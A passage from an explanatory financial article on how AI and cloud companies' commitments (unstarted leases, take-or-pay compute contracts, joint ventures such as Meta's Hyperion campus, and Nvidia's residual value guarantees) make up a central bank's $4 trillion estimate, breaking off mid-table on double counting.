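A tenant can leave a lease most cheaply before the building is handed over. Leases on unfinished buildings often set a final delivery date, after which the tenant can cancel or pay less rent. Construction and grid connections are delayed often enough that some tenants could realistically cancel this way. The conditions attached to some of Microsoft's leases may work similarly. But companies rarely publish such terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.3 trillion tenants could cancel. If the developer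 delivers on time, the tenant normally has to honour the lease or pay to be released from it.

A tenant can also look for someone else to take the space. When Oracle pulled back from an expansion at the campus it and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas, Particle News reported that Microsoft and Meta were in talks to secure capacity there. A tenant that transfers its lease usually needs the landlord's consent and often remains liable if the new tenant stops paying. If it sublets instead, it remains liable because its own lease continues. The Abilene talks also took place when nearly everyone in the market was short of capacity. If several hyperscalers wanted to leave at once, they would be competing for the same few replacement tenants.

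A tenant that finds nobody to take over the space can leave the building empty and keep paying rent. It would probably have to write down the asset it recorded at handover, which would reduce its profit, but the liability would remain until it had paid the rent. For a company as rich as Microsoft, this is the realistic worst case. In the $100 billion example, a tenant that leaves after five years still has about $67 billion to pay.

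Weaker tenants could also get out of a lease through bankruptcy. US law lets a bankrupt company reject a lease, and it limits the landlord's claim for future rent on a building to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with a cap of three years. If the tenant in the example failed on the day its 15-year lease started, the landlord could claim two and a quarter years' rent, or about $15 billion of the $100 billion. It might recover only part of that, since it would rank alongside other unsecured creditors. The landlord would get its building back and could look for a new tenant, but its own lenders would still expect repayment in full.

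## Purchase commitments for chips, computing capacity and power

Leases that have not started make up roughly a third of the ECB's estimate. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services in the future, probably make up most of the rest. The eight companies have ordered chips, memory and electricity years ahead, and some have agreed to buy computing capacity from one another or from smaller firms.

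A lease reaches the tenant's balance sheet when the building opens, but many purchase commitments never appear there in full. As in the earlier example of a ten-year computing contract, the only liability at any time is the unpaid bill for what the supplier has already delivered. If the supplier delivers servers, the buyer also records them as an asset. The buyer records any deposit it pays as an asset too, because the supplier owes it either the goods or the money.

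### What companies have to disclose

The US standard on commitments, ASC 440, requires companies to disclose some of these contracts in the notes to their accounts. It covers promises to pay fixed or minimum amounts for future goods or services, and it applies to a contract that meets three conditions:

- The buyer can't cancel it, or can do so only in narrow circumstances, such as by paying a penalty so large that it will almost certainly carry on.
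- The parties negotiated it as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will supply the goods or services.
- It has more than a year left to run.

The buyer must then describe the contract and disclose the total fixed payments, along with the amounts due in each of the next five years if it can determine them. The standard encourages but does not require companies to disclose the present value of the payments.

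The second condition greatly narrows the rule. If a data-centre developer borrows against Microsoft's promise to rent its computing, and both sides negotiated the contract with the loan in mind, Microsoft has to disclose the commitment. It might not have to disclose an ordinary order for memory chips from an established manufacturer. Under the standard, a buyer also does not have to investigate whether its supplier used the contract to raise money.

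Many companies disclose more than this, partly out of habit. The table that the SEC dropped in 2020 had a row for purchase obligations, which the SEC defined as enforceable contracts that specify the quantity, price and approximate timing. Every company split the row into the same four periods, from less than one year to more than five. The SEC replaced the table with a general duty to discuss material cash needs from known contracts. Without a common definition, a year-on-year rise can reflect a change in what the company counts. The old table would have made the eight companies much easier to compare, although it appeared only in annual reports and would not have given the ECB a clean second-quarter figure for most of its sample.

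### How firmly a contract binds the buyer

A buyer that refuses delivery under a firm order normally owes damages, not the full price. If it cancels an order for $10 billion of chips and the seller finds another customer at $8 billion, it owes about $2 billion plus costs. A take-or-pay contract is stricter. American courts have generally held that the buyer can keep its promise either by taking what it ordered or by making the minimum payment, so the supplier can collect that payment in full without deducting what it earns by selling elsewhere.

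| Promise | What the buyer pays if it takes nothing | Would a count based on filings include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm order | The seller's loss, up to the full price | Usually, at the full price |
| Cancellable order | Nothing, or a cancellation fee | Depends on the company |
| Take-or-pay contract | The agreed minimum | Yes, at the minimum |
| Announced intention | Nothing | No, until the company signs a contract |

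Buyers accept take-or-pay terms because they get scarce capacity at a lower price. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. The company named this as one of the main reasons for its operating loss.

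A company's announcements don't reliably show what it owes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of computing, a measure of electrical capacity rather than money. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Broadcom's filing, Anthropic's use of the extra capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. Announced plans can still lead to firm obligations. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it planned to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for the build-out.

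Press reports can differ from filings too. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a May report that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Anthropic's October prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) points out that the two figures may not cover the same agreements, so the filing doesn't show that the report was wrong. Still, a total based on announcements would be $85 billion higher than one based on the filed minimum.

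### When computing capacity is a lease

Under ASC 842, a contract for computing contains a lease, rather than only a service, if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. Control means that the customer receives nearly all the benefit of using the asset and decides how to use it. If the supplier can in practice swap the asset for another and would gain by doing so, there is no identified asset and therefore no lease.

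A customer that buys the use of 10,000 GPUs from a pool of 100,000 is buying a service, because the cloud company chooses which machines do the work. If the contract instead names a hall with 10,000 particular GPUs that the supplier can't reassign, and the customer decides what to run on them, it probably contains a lease. The work and the price may be the same in both cases.

Before the machines are ready, this choice affects only where the contract appears, with a lease counted under leases not yet commenced and a service contract under purchase commitments. Once the owner hands over the machines, the lease moves onto the balance sheet and drops out of a count like the ECB's, while the service contract stays in the count until the customer has paid the last bill. If companies move from leases to services, the off-balance-sheet total will therefore stay higher for longer, even if they commit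 no more money.

Anthropic both buys time on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, an alternative to GPUs) through Google's cloud and leases TPU equipment under separate arrangements with Broadcom.

### Chips, memory and manufacturing capacity

Nvidia and Broadcom outsource most of their chip manufacturing. A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, other firms make the fast memory that sits beside them, and a packaging step then joins the two. New factories take years to build, so manufacturers want orders, and sometimes deposits, before they add capacity.

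Nvidia's orders have grown very quickly. In October 2025 it reported about $50 billion in supply commitments. By August 2026 its commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports commitments of $390 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, or $540 billion including all commitments to suppliers and customers. The $390 billion presumably covers supply commitments. It equals about ten months of Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

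Nvidia's orders for parts are less like debt than most of the other contracts in the total. Nvidia turns the parts into products and sells them, often within months, so the sales should pay for the orders. But it can lose money if it can't sell what it has ordered. In the spring of 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for goods it had committed to buy but not yet received.

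Besides its commitments as a buyer, Broadcom has agreed to provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks until 2031, under a supply assurance agreement that Tom's Hardware also describes. Broadcom needs manufacturing capacity to meet that agreement. If it reserves the capacity with firm orders, those orders belong in the ECB's count, although the supply agreement itself is not a purchase commitment.

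The hyperscalers also buy chips and servers. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, though the video rights have little to do with AI. That total is nearly half of what the Fed counted in contracts and guarantees at seven companies a quarter earlier. Alphabet must have accounted for a large share of the Fed's count, signed many new contracts over the summer, or included contracts that the Fed left out.

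### Computing that hyperscalers rent from smaller firms

Some hyperscalers rent computing capacity from smaller specialists when they can't build fast enough. In November 2025, for example, IREN, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI computing, announced a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with Nvidia GPUs at its site in Texas. Microsoft agreed to pay 20% in advance. The prepayment goes on Microsoft's balance sheet as an asset, while the remaining commitment stays off it at first. Depending on the contract's terms, that remainder counts as either a lease that has not started or a purchase commitment.

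The smaller firm usually has to borrow to buy the chips, so these contracts closely fit the ECB's description of promised payments that someone else borrows against. The payments also depend on the smaller firm delivering on time. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A buyer normally doesn't have to pay for computing it hasn't received, and a long delay may let it cancel. Some of these commitments may therefore never be paid, even if the buyer still wants the capacity.

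### Electricity

A data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $700 million a year, or $14 billion over a 20-year contract. The chips cost more, and they wear out or become outdated much sooner than a power contract ends. Epoch AI estimates that roughly $35 billion of debt was raised to buy TPU systems for Anthropic with slightly more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity.

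Companies can account for a power contract in several ways:

- A contract to buy electricity for the company's own use is normally a purchase commitment.
- If the buyer takes nearly all the output of a particular plant and controls how it runs, the contract contains a lease. Alphabet's figure of $130.5 billion for leases not yet started covers energy as well as data centres.
- If no electricity changes hands and the parties only settle the difference between an agreed price and the market price, the contract is a derivative. The company records it on the balance sheet at its current value.

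Electricity commitments are also easy to undercount. Many contracts with wind and solar farms oblige the buyer to pay for whatever the farm produces, so the buyer may pay for 20 years without having a fixed amount to report. Some companies may estimate the amount, while others may describe the contract in words and leave it out of the total.

### What the latest filings include

Three of the ECB's eight companies published large totals for their purchase commitments in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's latest total comes from a 10 November amendment to its prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

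| Company and date | Amount | When it falls due | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 30 September | $924.4 billion | Some of it after 2031 | Chips, servers, electricity and video rights, but not leases or guarantees |
| Nvidia, 25 October | $390 billion | Probably within a few years, as is usual for component orders | Probably orders from suppliers only |
| Anthropic, 30 September, plus later contracts | $900.9 billion | $70.7 billion within 12 months, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all the rest from 2031 to 2045 | Purchases and leases together, mostly for computing |

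The three amounts add up to $2.2 trillion, but the sum means little. Anthropic includes leases, while Alphabet reports them separately, along with $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Some spending is also counted in more than one company's amount. All three amounts are at least three months newer than the ECB's, and such commitments were growing fast at the time.

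### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail what makes up a total like this, because a company must describe its important contracts when it first sells shares to the public. The table combines Sean's account of the amended filing of 2 November with details from Zinner and from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a September report on an earlier draft.

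| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Owed regardless of use, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
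| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion in the draft | Probably five years | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | – | AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |
| Google and others (later TPU capacity) | Estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and other conditions; not in the total |

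Anthropic also has contracts with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller computing providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing. Of this, $389.9 billion goes to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, leaving about $85 billion for the other providers.

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion, are take-or-pay in substance. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still have to pay the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. It can leave these contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, so low demand for Claude would not allow it to leave.

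The SpaceXAI contracts are much looser. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. Anthropic's spending should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, when it expects SpaceXAI to have delivered all the capacity. The initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at those points, it would pay SpaceXAI for five to seven months from December, or roughly $15 billion to $22 billion. This unavoidable amount is less than a fifth of the headline figure. SpaceXAI can also end the contracts, so Anthropic can't fully rely on keeping the capacity until 2029.

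Broadcom's leases are firm, but they come with financing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that Anthropic can use to pay its chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the loan instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic draws on the notes, its recorded debt will rise as it pays its rent.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent on Anthropic's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The draft's $161.2 billion may well cover the same leases, since $161.2 billion paid evenly over five years is worth about $125 billion today when discounted at 9%. If so, more than a fifth of the $161.2 billion is interest.

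### Conditions behind the total

The amended filing of 2 November put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of this comes from agreements that a party has the right to end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining finance, a site or regulatory approval. If a supplier couldn't borrow enough to buy the chips, Anthropic's commitments would therefore fall along with its capacity.

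The amount Anthropic could avoid paying may be larger than $213.8 billion. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September, whereas a year of the SpaceXAI contracts should cost about $35 billion, so the figure almost certainly excludes those contracts. Anthropic may have counted them as firm because neither side can cancel them yet, or it may have included only the months before cancellation is possible. If it counted them in full as firm, it could avoid paying roughly $310 billion, or about a third of its total.

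The published totals for Anthropic also show how much depends on what the person counting decides to include. Within six weeks, journalists reported all of these from versions of the same prospectus:

- KSL's figure of $518 billion covers six partners and includes the SpaceXAI contracts. The company told investors that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for almost exactly that share, so the company seems to have treated SpaceXAI and AMD as less firm.
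- Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of signed deals with the estimate for later TPU capacity.
- Kahn's "as much as $750 billion" adds chip leases to the cloud purchases. The arithmetic works only if it also includes the top of the TPU estimate.
- The $895.4 billion in the November amendment includes contracts signed after September but excludes estimates. Radar Digital puts those estimates at a further $150 billion to $175 billion.

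None of these figures is wrong, but they differ by almost $400 billion for the same company's contracts. The ECB had to make the same decisions for eight companies.

### How much of the ECB's estimate Anthropic could explain

Anthropic's November total equals about 22% of $4 trillion, but it is too recent to use for the second quarter because the company signed or enlarged several of its biggest contracts after June. Zinner notes that the totals are blank in the October filing's commitments table, so a figure for 30 June has to come from the individual contracts.

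The minimums in the draft prospectus are probably closer to the June position. They were $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, or about $252 billion together. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June gives about $574 billion, or 14% of $4 trillion. This total could be too high, because Anthropic may treat part of the cloud contracts as leases, and that part would be counted twice. It could also be too low, because Anthropic began signing contracts with SpaceXAI in May, and some of its deals with smaller providers may date from before the end of June.

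A reasonable range is therefore a little over $300 billion to about $600 billion. That would explain between a third and three-fifths of the usual $1 trillion gap between the ECB's estimate and the Fed's. The $895.4 billion figure would explain nearly all of the gap if the ECB had used it. But Anthropic filed that figure only 16 days before the Review came out, and it includes contracts from well after the ECB's cut-off.

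## Joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and guarantees

Some of the largest new data centres belong to separate entities that borrow the money to build them. A technology company may own part of such an entity, rent the building from it and guarantee the building's future value without recording any of the entity's debt on its own balance sheet. The rent and the guarantee are still the company's own commitments, so they could appear in an estimate like the ECB's.

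### How a separate entity borrows

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity set up to own particular assets, such as a data centre or a batch of chips, and borrow against them. People often call it a joint venture if two or more investors own it. The vehicle's lenders can normally claim its assets and income but not its owners' other property, so they assess the loan mainly by the vehicle's contracts, above all the tenant's lease. Banks often support these vehicles with funding lines, according to the BIS.

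Suppose a technology company and an investment fund set up a vehicle to build a $100 data centre. The company puts in $4, the fund puts in $16 and the vehicle borrows the other $80. The company includes the vehicle's assets and debts in its own accounts, which is called consolidation, only if it controls the vehicle.

| In the company's accounts | Without consolidation | With consolidation |
| --- | --- | --- |
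| Assets | $4 stake in the vehicle | $100 data centre |
| Debt | None | $80 |
| Share of the vehicle that belongs to the fund | Not shown | $16 |

The company's stake is worth $4 in both columns, but consolidation makes the company look far more indebted. The fund may not report the $80 as its own debt either, because investment funds normally record such stakes at market value. In that case the loan appears only in the accounts of the vehicle, which is usually private.

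### The US test for consolidation

The US standard on consolidation, ASC 810, usually looks at votes first. A company consolidates an entity if it holds more than half of them. Votes are a poor guide to a vehicle whose contracts settle most decisions in advance, so the standard has a second test for what it calls variable interest entities. Roughly, these are entities with too little equity to finance themselves without further support, or whose shareholders lack the usual powers and risks of owners. A company must consolidate one if it meets both of these conditions:

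- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to gains, that could be significant to the entity.

The standard calls a company that meets both conditions the primary beneficiary. A company can therefore bear most of the losses and still leave the vehicle out of its accounts, as long as someone else makes the decisions that matter most. If unrelated owners must agree on all those decisions, none of them has the power, so none consolidates the vehicle.

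An earlier version of the rule, written after the energy company Enron collapsed, normally required the party that would absorb most of a vehicle's expected losses to consolidate it. After banks took back vehicles they had kept off their books, American standard-setters replaced that version in 2009, partly because companies could design a vehicle to avoid consolidation under the calculation. The current test is harder to game with arithmetic, but it relies more on judgement about which decisions matter most.

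### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is using such a structure for its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. They agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes, or roughly $21.6 billion from Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion from Meta. The budget covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. It doesn't seem to cover the chips, which would cost much more.

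Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction to the venture, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back. The deal therefore returned some of the money Meta had already spent and covered most of the remaining cost.

Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others. Lichtenberg reports that the bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. The rating is high for debt that depends on a single unfinished campus, and it makes sense only because of Meta's promises. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee encouraged a bidding war among lenders.

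Investors still wanted about a percentage point more than Meta was paying on its own long-dated bonds that autumn. On $27 billion, that adds about $270 million a year, which the venture has to recover mainly through Meta's rent. Meta seems to have accepted the higher cost to keep the debt off its balance sheet and have the option to leave.

### The lease and the guarantee

Meta's leases on the campus start in 2029. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reports committed rent of about $12.31 billion. The lease on each property has an initial term of four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The committed rent averages about $3.1 billion a year, so staying for the full 20 years at the same rent would cost roughly $62 billion, about five times what Meta has committed to.

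Four years of rent would repay only a small part of the bonds. A rough calculation assumes $27 billion borrowed at 6.58% and repaid in equal yearly amounts over 20 years. The payments would be about $2.5 billion a year, which is less than Meta's rent. But most of the early payments would go on interest, so the borrower would still owe about $24 billion after four years. A cautious lender would not accept that risk without protection against Meta leaving.

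Meta provides the protection through a residual value guarantee. If it ends a lease or decides not to renew, and certain other conditions hold, it pays the difference between the property's value at that time and an agreed threshold. The thresholds for all the properties total about $28 billion and fall over time, presumably in step with the debt. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation.

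The table shows what might happen if Meta left the whole campus after four years. It assumes that the thresholds have fallen to $25 billion by then, that $24 billion of debt remains, and that the other conditions for payment are met. Meta has not published the threshold for that date.

| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta pays under the guarantee | Left for the owners after the debt | Meta's total, including four years' rent |
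| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 billion | Nothing | $6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $17.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $1 billion | $27.3 billion |

In the last row, Meta pays about as much for four years' use as the whole campus cost to build, but it still owes nothing on the bonds themselves. The entity that issued them owes the $24 billion and has to raise it by selling the campus, finding new tenants or collecting on the guarantee. Blue Owl's funds would normally owe nothing more once they had paid their share of the construction costs, but they could lose what they had invested, and Meta could lose what it had invested in its 20% stake.

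The bondholders could lose money in three ways. Meta might be unable to pay, which seems unlikely for such a profitable company. A condition of the guarantee might not be met, a risk that is hard for outsiders to judge because Meta's accounts don't list the conditions. Or the campus might lose its value after the guarantee expires, which matters less because a well-designed loan would have little left to repay after 16 years.

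Meta put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. This consists of the $12.31 billion of rent, the guarantee of about $28 billion, the $2.37 billion at which Meta carried its stake, and about $3.3 billion it still expected to put into the venture. Meta's maximum exposure is well above the cost of the campus, even though it owns only a fifth of the venture.

### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

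The venture is a variable interest entity, and Meta bears a large share of its potential losses. Meta can therefore leave the venture off its balance sheet only if it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most. Meta concluded that these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and that it does not have the power to make them.

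This has some logic, because if Meta can leave after four years and the buildings last for decades, the venture's profits could depend heavily on who rents them next. But Meta also manages the construction and provides administrative and property services. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) points to the awkward contrast between Meta, which knows how to run data centres, and Blue Owl, which is an investment company. If Meta renews every lease for 20 years, the venture will also have little remarketing to do for most of that time.

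According to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, marked the decision as a "key audit matter" in the company's annual report. American auditors use this label, normally worded "critical audit matter", for subjects that required especially difficult or subjective judgement. Press reports called it a warning, but it doesn't mean that the auditor disagreed with the company's accounting.

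Meta's accounts rest on three judgements about the same campus. Meta discloses only four years of rent, which implies that it isn't reasonably certain to renew. It records no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment "not probable". It also says that remarketing matters most to the venture. The more certain Meta is to stay, the weaker its judgements about renewal and remarketing become. If it is likely to leave, its judgement about the guarantee depends on the campus keeping its value.

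All three can still be right at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, a 20% chance that it leaves a campus that has kept its value, and a 20% chance that it leaves and has to pay $10 billion. Meta would record nothing for the guarantee, because renewal is not reasonably certain and payment is not probable, although its expected cost would be $2 billion. Both terms require a high likelihood, so a structure with moderate odds can meet neither. Meta's treatment looks defensible under the rules, but the rules give readers of the balance sheet very little information about a risk like this.

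A company has to reconsider whether it is the primary beneficiary as circumstances change, for example if it gains control over who rents the buildings. Meta's long-term bonds stood at $58.75 billion at the end of March, so another $27 billion would have increased them by nearly half. But consolidating the venture might not add the full $27 billion as debt. If a separate company on Blue Owl's side issued the bonds, part of the amount could appear as Blue Owl's share of the venture instead.

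Meta seems ready to use similar arrangements elsewhere. In March 2026 it approved a plan to dispose of $1.48 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, by contributing them to a third party with which it would develop data centres.

### How companies record a guarantee

As a tenant, Meta follows the lease standard, which requires it to count a guarantee on the building it rents only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. Most guarantees of another company's obligations fall under a different standard, ASC 460, which normally requires the guarantor to record a liability at the start, even if it will probably never have to pay. The liability equals the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly the fee an unrelated company would charge to take on the same risk.

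The guarantor must also disclose the most it could have to pay, if it can estimate that amount. The maximum is undiscounted, and the guarantor doesn't subtract anything it might recover, such as the value of a building it could take over.

The two amounts can be very far apart. Suppose a company guarantees up to $20 billion, with a 10% chance that the guarantee costs it $8 billion and a 90% chance that it costs nothing. The expected cost is

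10% × $8 billion = $0.8 billion

The company would record a liability of about that size. Discounting for the time before any payment would lower the figure slightly, and the compensation a guarantor would want for the risk would raise it slightly. The company would disclose a maximum possible payment of $20 billion in its notes, 25 times the expected cost.

Neither the maximum nor the expected cost of a group of guarantees shows how likely they are to be triggered together. Five $8 billion guarantees, each with a 10% chance of being triggered, have a combined expected cost of $4 billion. The chance of having to pay the full $40 billion is one in 100,000 if the risks are unrelated, but could be 10% if all five depend on whether demand for AI holds up.

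### Guarantees of chip values

Chip designers' guarantees of resale value work much like Meta's guarantee for Hyperion. For example, a vehicle might borrow $7 billion toward buying $10 billion of chips, then rent them to an AI company for three years. If the rent repays $4 billion of the loan, the vehicle still has to recover $3 billion from the chips. If the chip designer has guaranteed that the chips will be worth at least $3 billion after the three years and they sell for only $1 billion, the designer pays the vehicle $2 billion.

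Chips are riskier to guarantee than buildings because they lose value much faster, partly because of the chip designer's own new products. A new generation that does the same work for half the cost will lower the price of the old one. If demand slumped, the designer could both sell fewer new chips and owe more on its guarantees of old ones.

The same companies often invest in the customers whose loans they support. According to 樊, the Fed calls this "circular financing", in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. 樊 also reports that the Fed thinks the suppliers' exposure to a downturn could be much greater than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

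### Nvidia and other firms' leases

Data-centre developers want tenants with strong credit, which many AI companies lack. A richer company can solve the problem by promising to pay if the tenant doesn't. According to Lichtenberg's account of the Fed's report, this lets companies with strong credit support weaker projects without an immediate, direct effect on their own balance sheets. In September 2025, for instance, Google agreed to guarantee $1.4 billion of the lease obligations that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, owed to the bitcoin miner Cipher. In return, Google got the right to buy about 5% of Cipher.

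Nvidia has since done this on a far larger scale. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus that SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese group SoftBank, is building in Piketon, Ohio. OpenAI will rent the data centres for 20 years, and they will contain almost exclusively Nvidia equipment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* identifies the contract as a residual value guaranty covering the cost of power and transmission as well as the data centres.

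The $105 billion is a cap, and Nvidia does not carry the full risk yet. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, on the terms. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres become ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Its exposure then falls as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts of capacity beyond the initial 4.25 gigawatts.

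Kress estimated that each generation of equipment on the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, that would be $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the whole guarantee. This helps explain why Nvidia would accept such a large risk for a customer. But the sales and the guarantee depend on the same tenant. If OpenAI can't pay its rent, it is unlikely to buy the next generation of chips, and any replacement tenant would have to want a site built for Nvidia chips.

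Nvidia's maximum gross exposure under its guarantees has continued to rise. In August it was $108.5 billion, made up of $105 billion for the Ohio guarantee and $3.5 billion for the data-centre leases of smaller cloud companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the latest figure at $118 billion. The part connected with OpenAI is still capped at $105 billion, so the rest must have grown to about $13 billion in one quarter. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of these guarantees by 25 October.

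Some promises work like guarantees without having the name:

- Nvidia has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. Until it does, it is the tenant, and its credit supports the project.
- Hudson Labs, a financial research service, notes that Nvidia has agreed to buy computing capacity from some cloud companies if they can't sell it to anyone else.
- Meta has a similar obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which shrinks if the provider finds other customers.

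A company could list the last two kinds with its purchase commitments, with its guarantees or on a separate line. Both kinds are likely to cost the most when computing capacity is plentiful and the buyer has the least use for it.

The published guarantee amounts also help to split the Fed's $2 trillion between take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The latest maximums are $118 billion for Nvidia and $98.5 billion for Alphabet, and Meta's Hyperion guarantee adds about $28 billion. The total is roughly $245 billion, or 12% of the $2 trillion, though Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee after the second quarter. Other companies may also have guarantees, and Meta may have given more since March. Even so, take-or-pay contracts probably make up most of the $2 trillion, so most of it is less conditional than the word "guarantees" might suggest.

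### What the ECB's figure probably includes

The ECB's phrase "cash flow commitments" suggests that it counted what the eight companies have promised to pay, not what the vehicles have borrowed. The table applies that reading to Hyperion, which is an inference from the ECB's wording and Meta's accounts rather than a breakdown from the ECB.

| Part of the structure | Amount | Probably in the ECB's total? |
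| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's rent for the first four years | $12.3 billion | Yes, as a lease not yet commenced |
| Meta's residual value guarantee | About $28 billion | Yes, at the maximum |
| Money Meta still has to put into the venture | About $3.3 billion | Perhaps, if the ECB counted promises to invest |
| Rent if Meta renews for 16 more years | About $49 billion at the same yearly rent | No, because Meta has not promised it |
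| Bonds sold to PIMCO and others | Up to about $27 billion | No, because another entity owes them |

On this reading, Hyperion adds about $40 billion to the ECB's estimate, roughly one and a half times what the campus costs to develop. Adding the bonds would count much of the same money twice, since the rent and the guarantee are meant to repay them. Adding Meta's $45.99 billion maximum exposure to its total for leases not yet commenced could also count the $12.3 billion of rent twice, because the rent should be in both figures.

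Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee in August, after both quarter-ends that the ECB might have used, so the guarantee doesn't belong in a second-quarter total. However, Nvidia included it in the table of maximum exposures published with its July accounts. If the ECB copied the total from that table, the guarantee raised its estimate by $105 billion, or about 2.6% of $4 trillion.

If later counts include the guarantee, they will indirectly include some of OpenAI's obligations even though OpenAI is not in the sample. If one company in the sample guarantees another's obligations, a simple sum counts those obligations twice. For example, if Alphabet guarantees Anthropic's rent, the sum includes both Anthropic's lease and Alphabet's guarantee, although the landlord can collect the rent only once.

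## Why the total is not the same as $4 trillion of debt

The eight companies' commitments overlap when one guarantees another company's lease, and also when they buy from one another or promise one another money. Their contracts also differ a lot in how closely they resemble debt.

### Double counting along the supply chain

Suppose an AI developer promises to buy $100 billion of computing from a cloud company. The cloud company leases data centres and orders chips to serve the developer, and the chip designer reserves manufacturing capacity. A simple sum of commitments includes every contract in this chain.

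| Contract | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer buys computing from the cloud company | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| The cloud company leases data centres | $40 billion | $140 billion |
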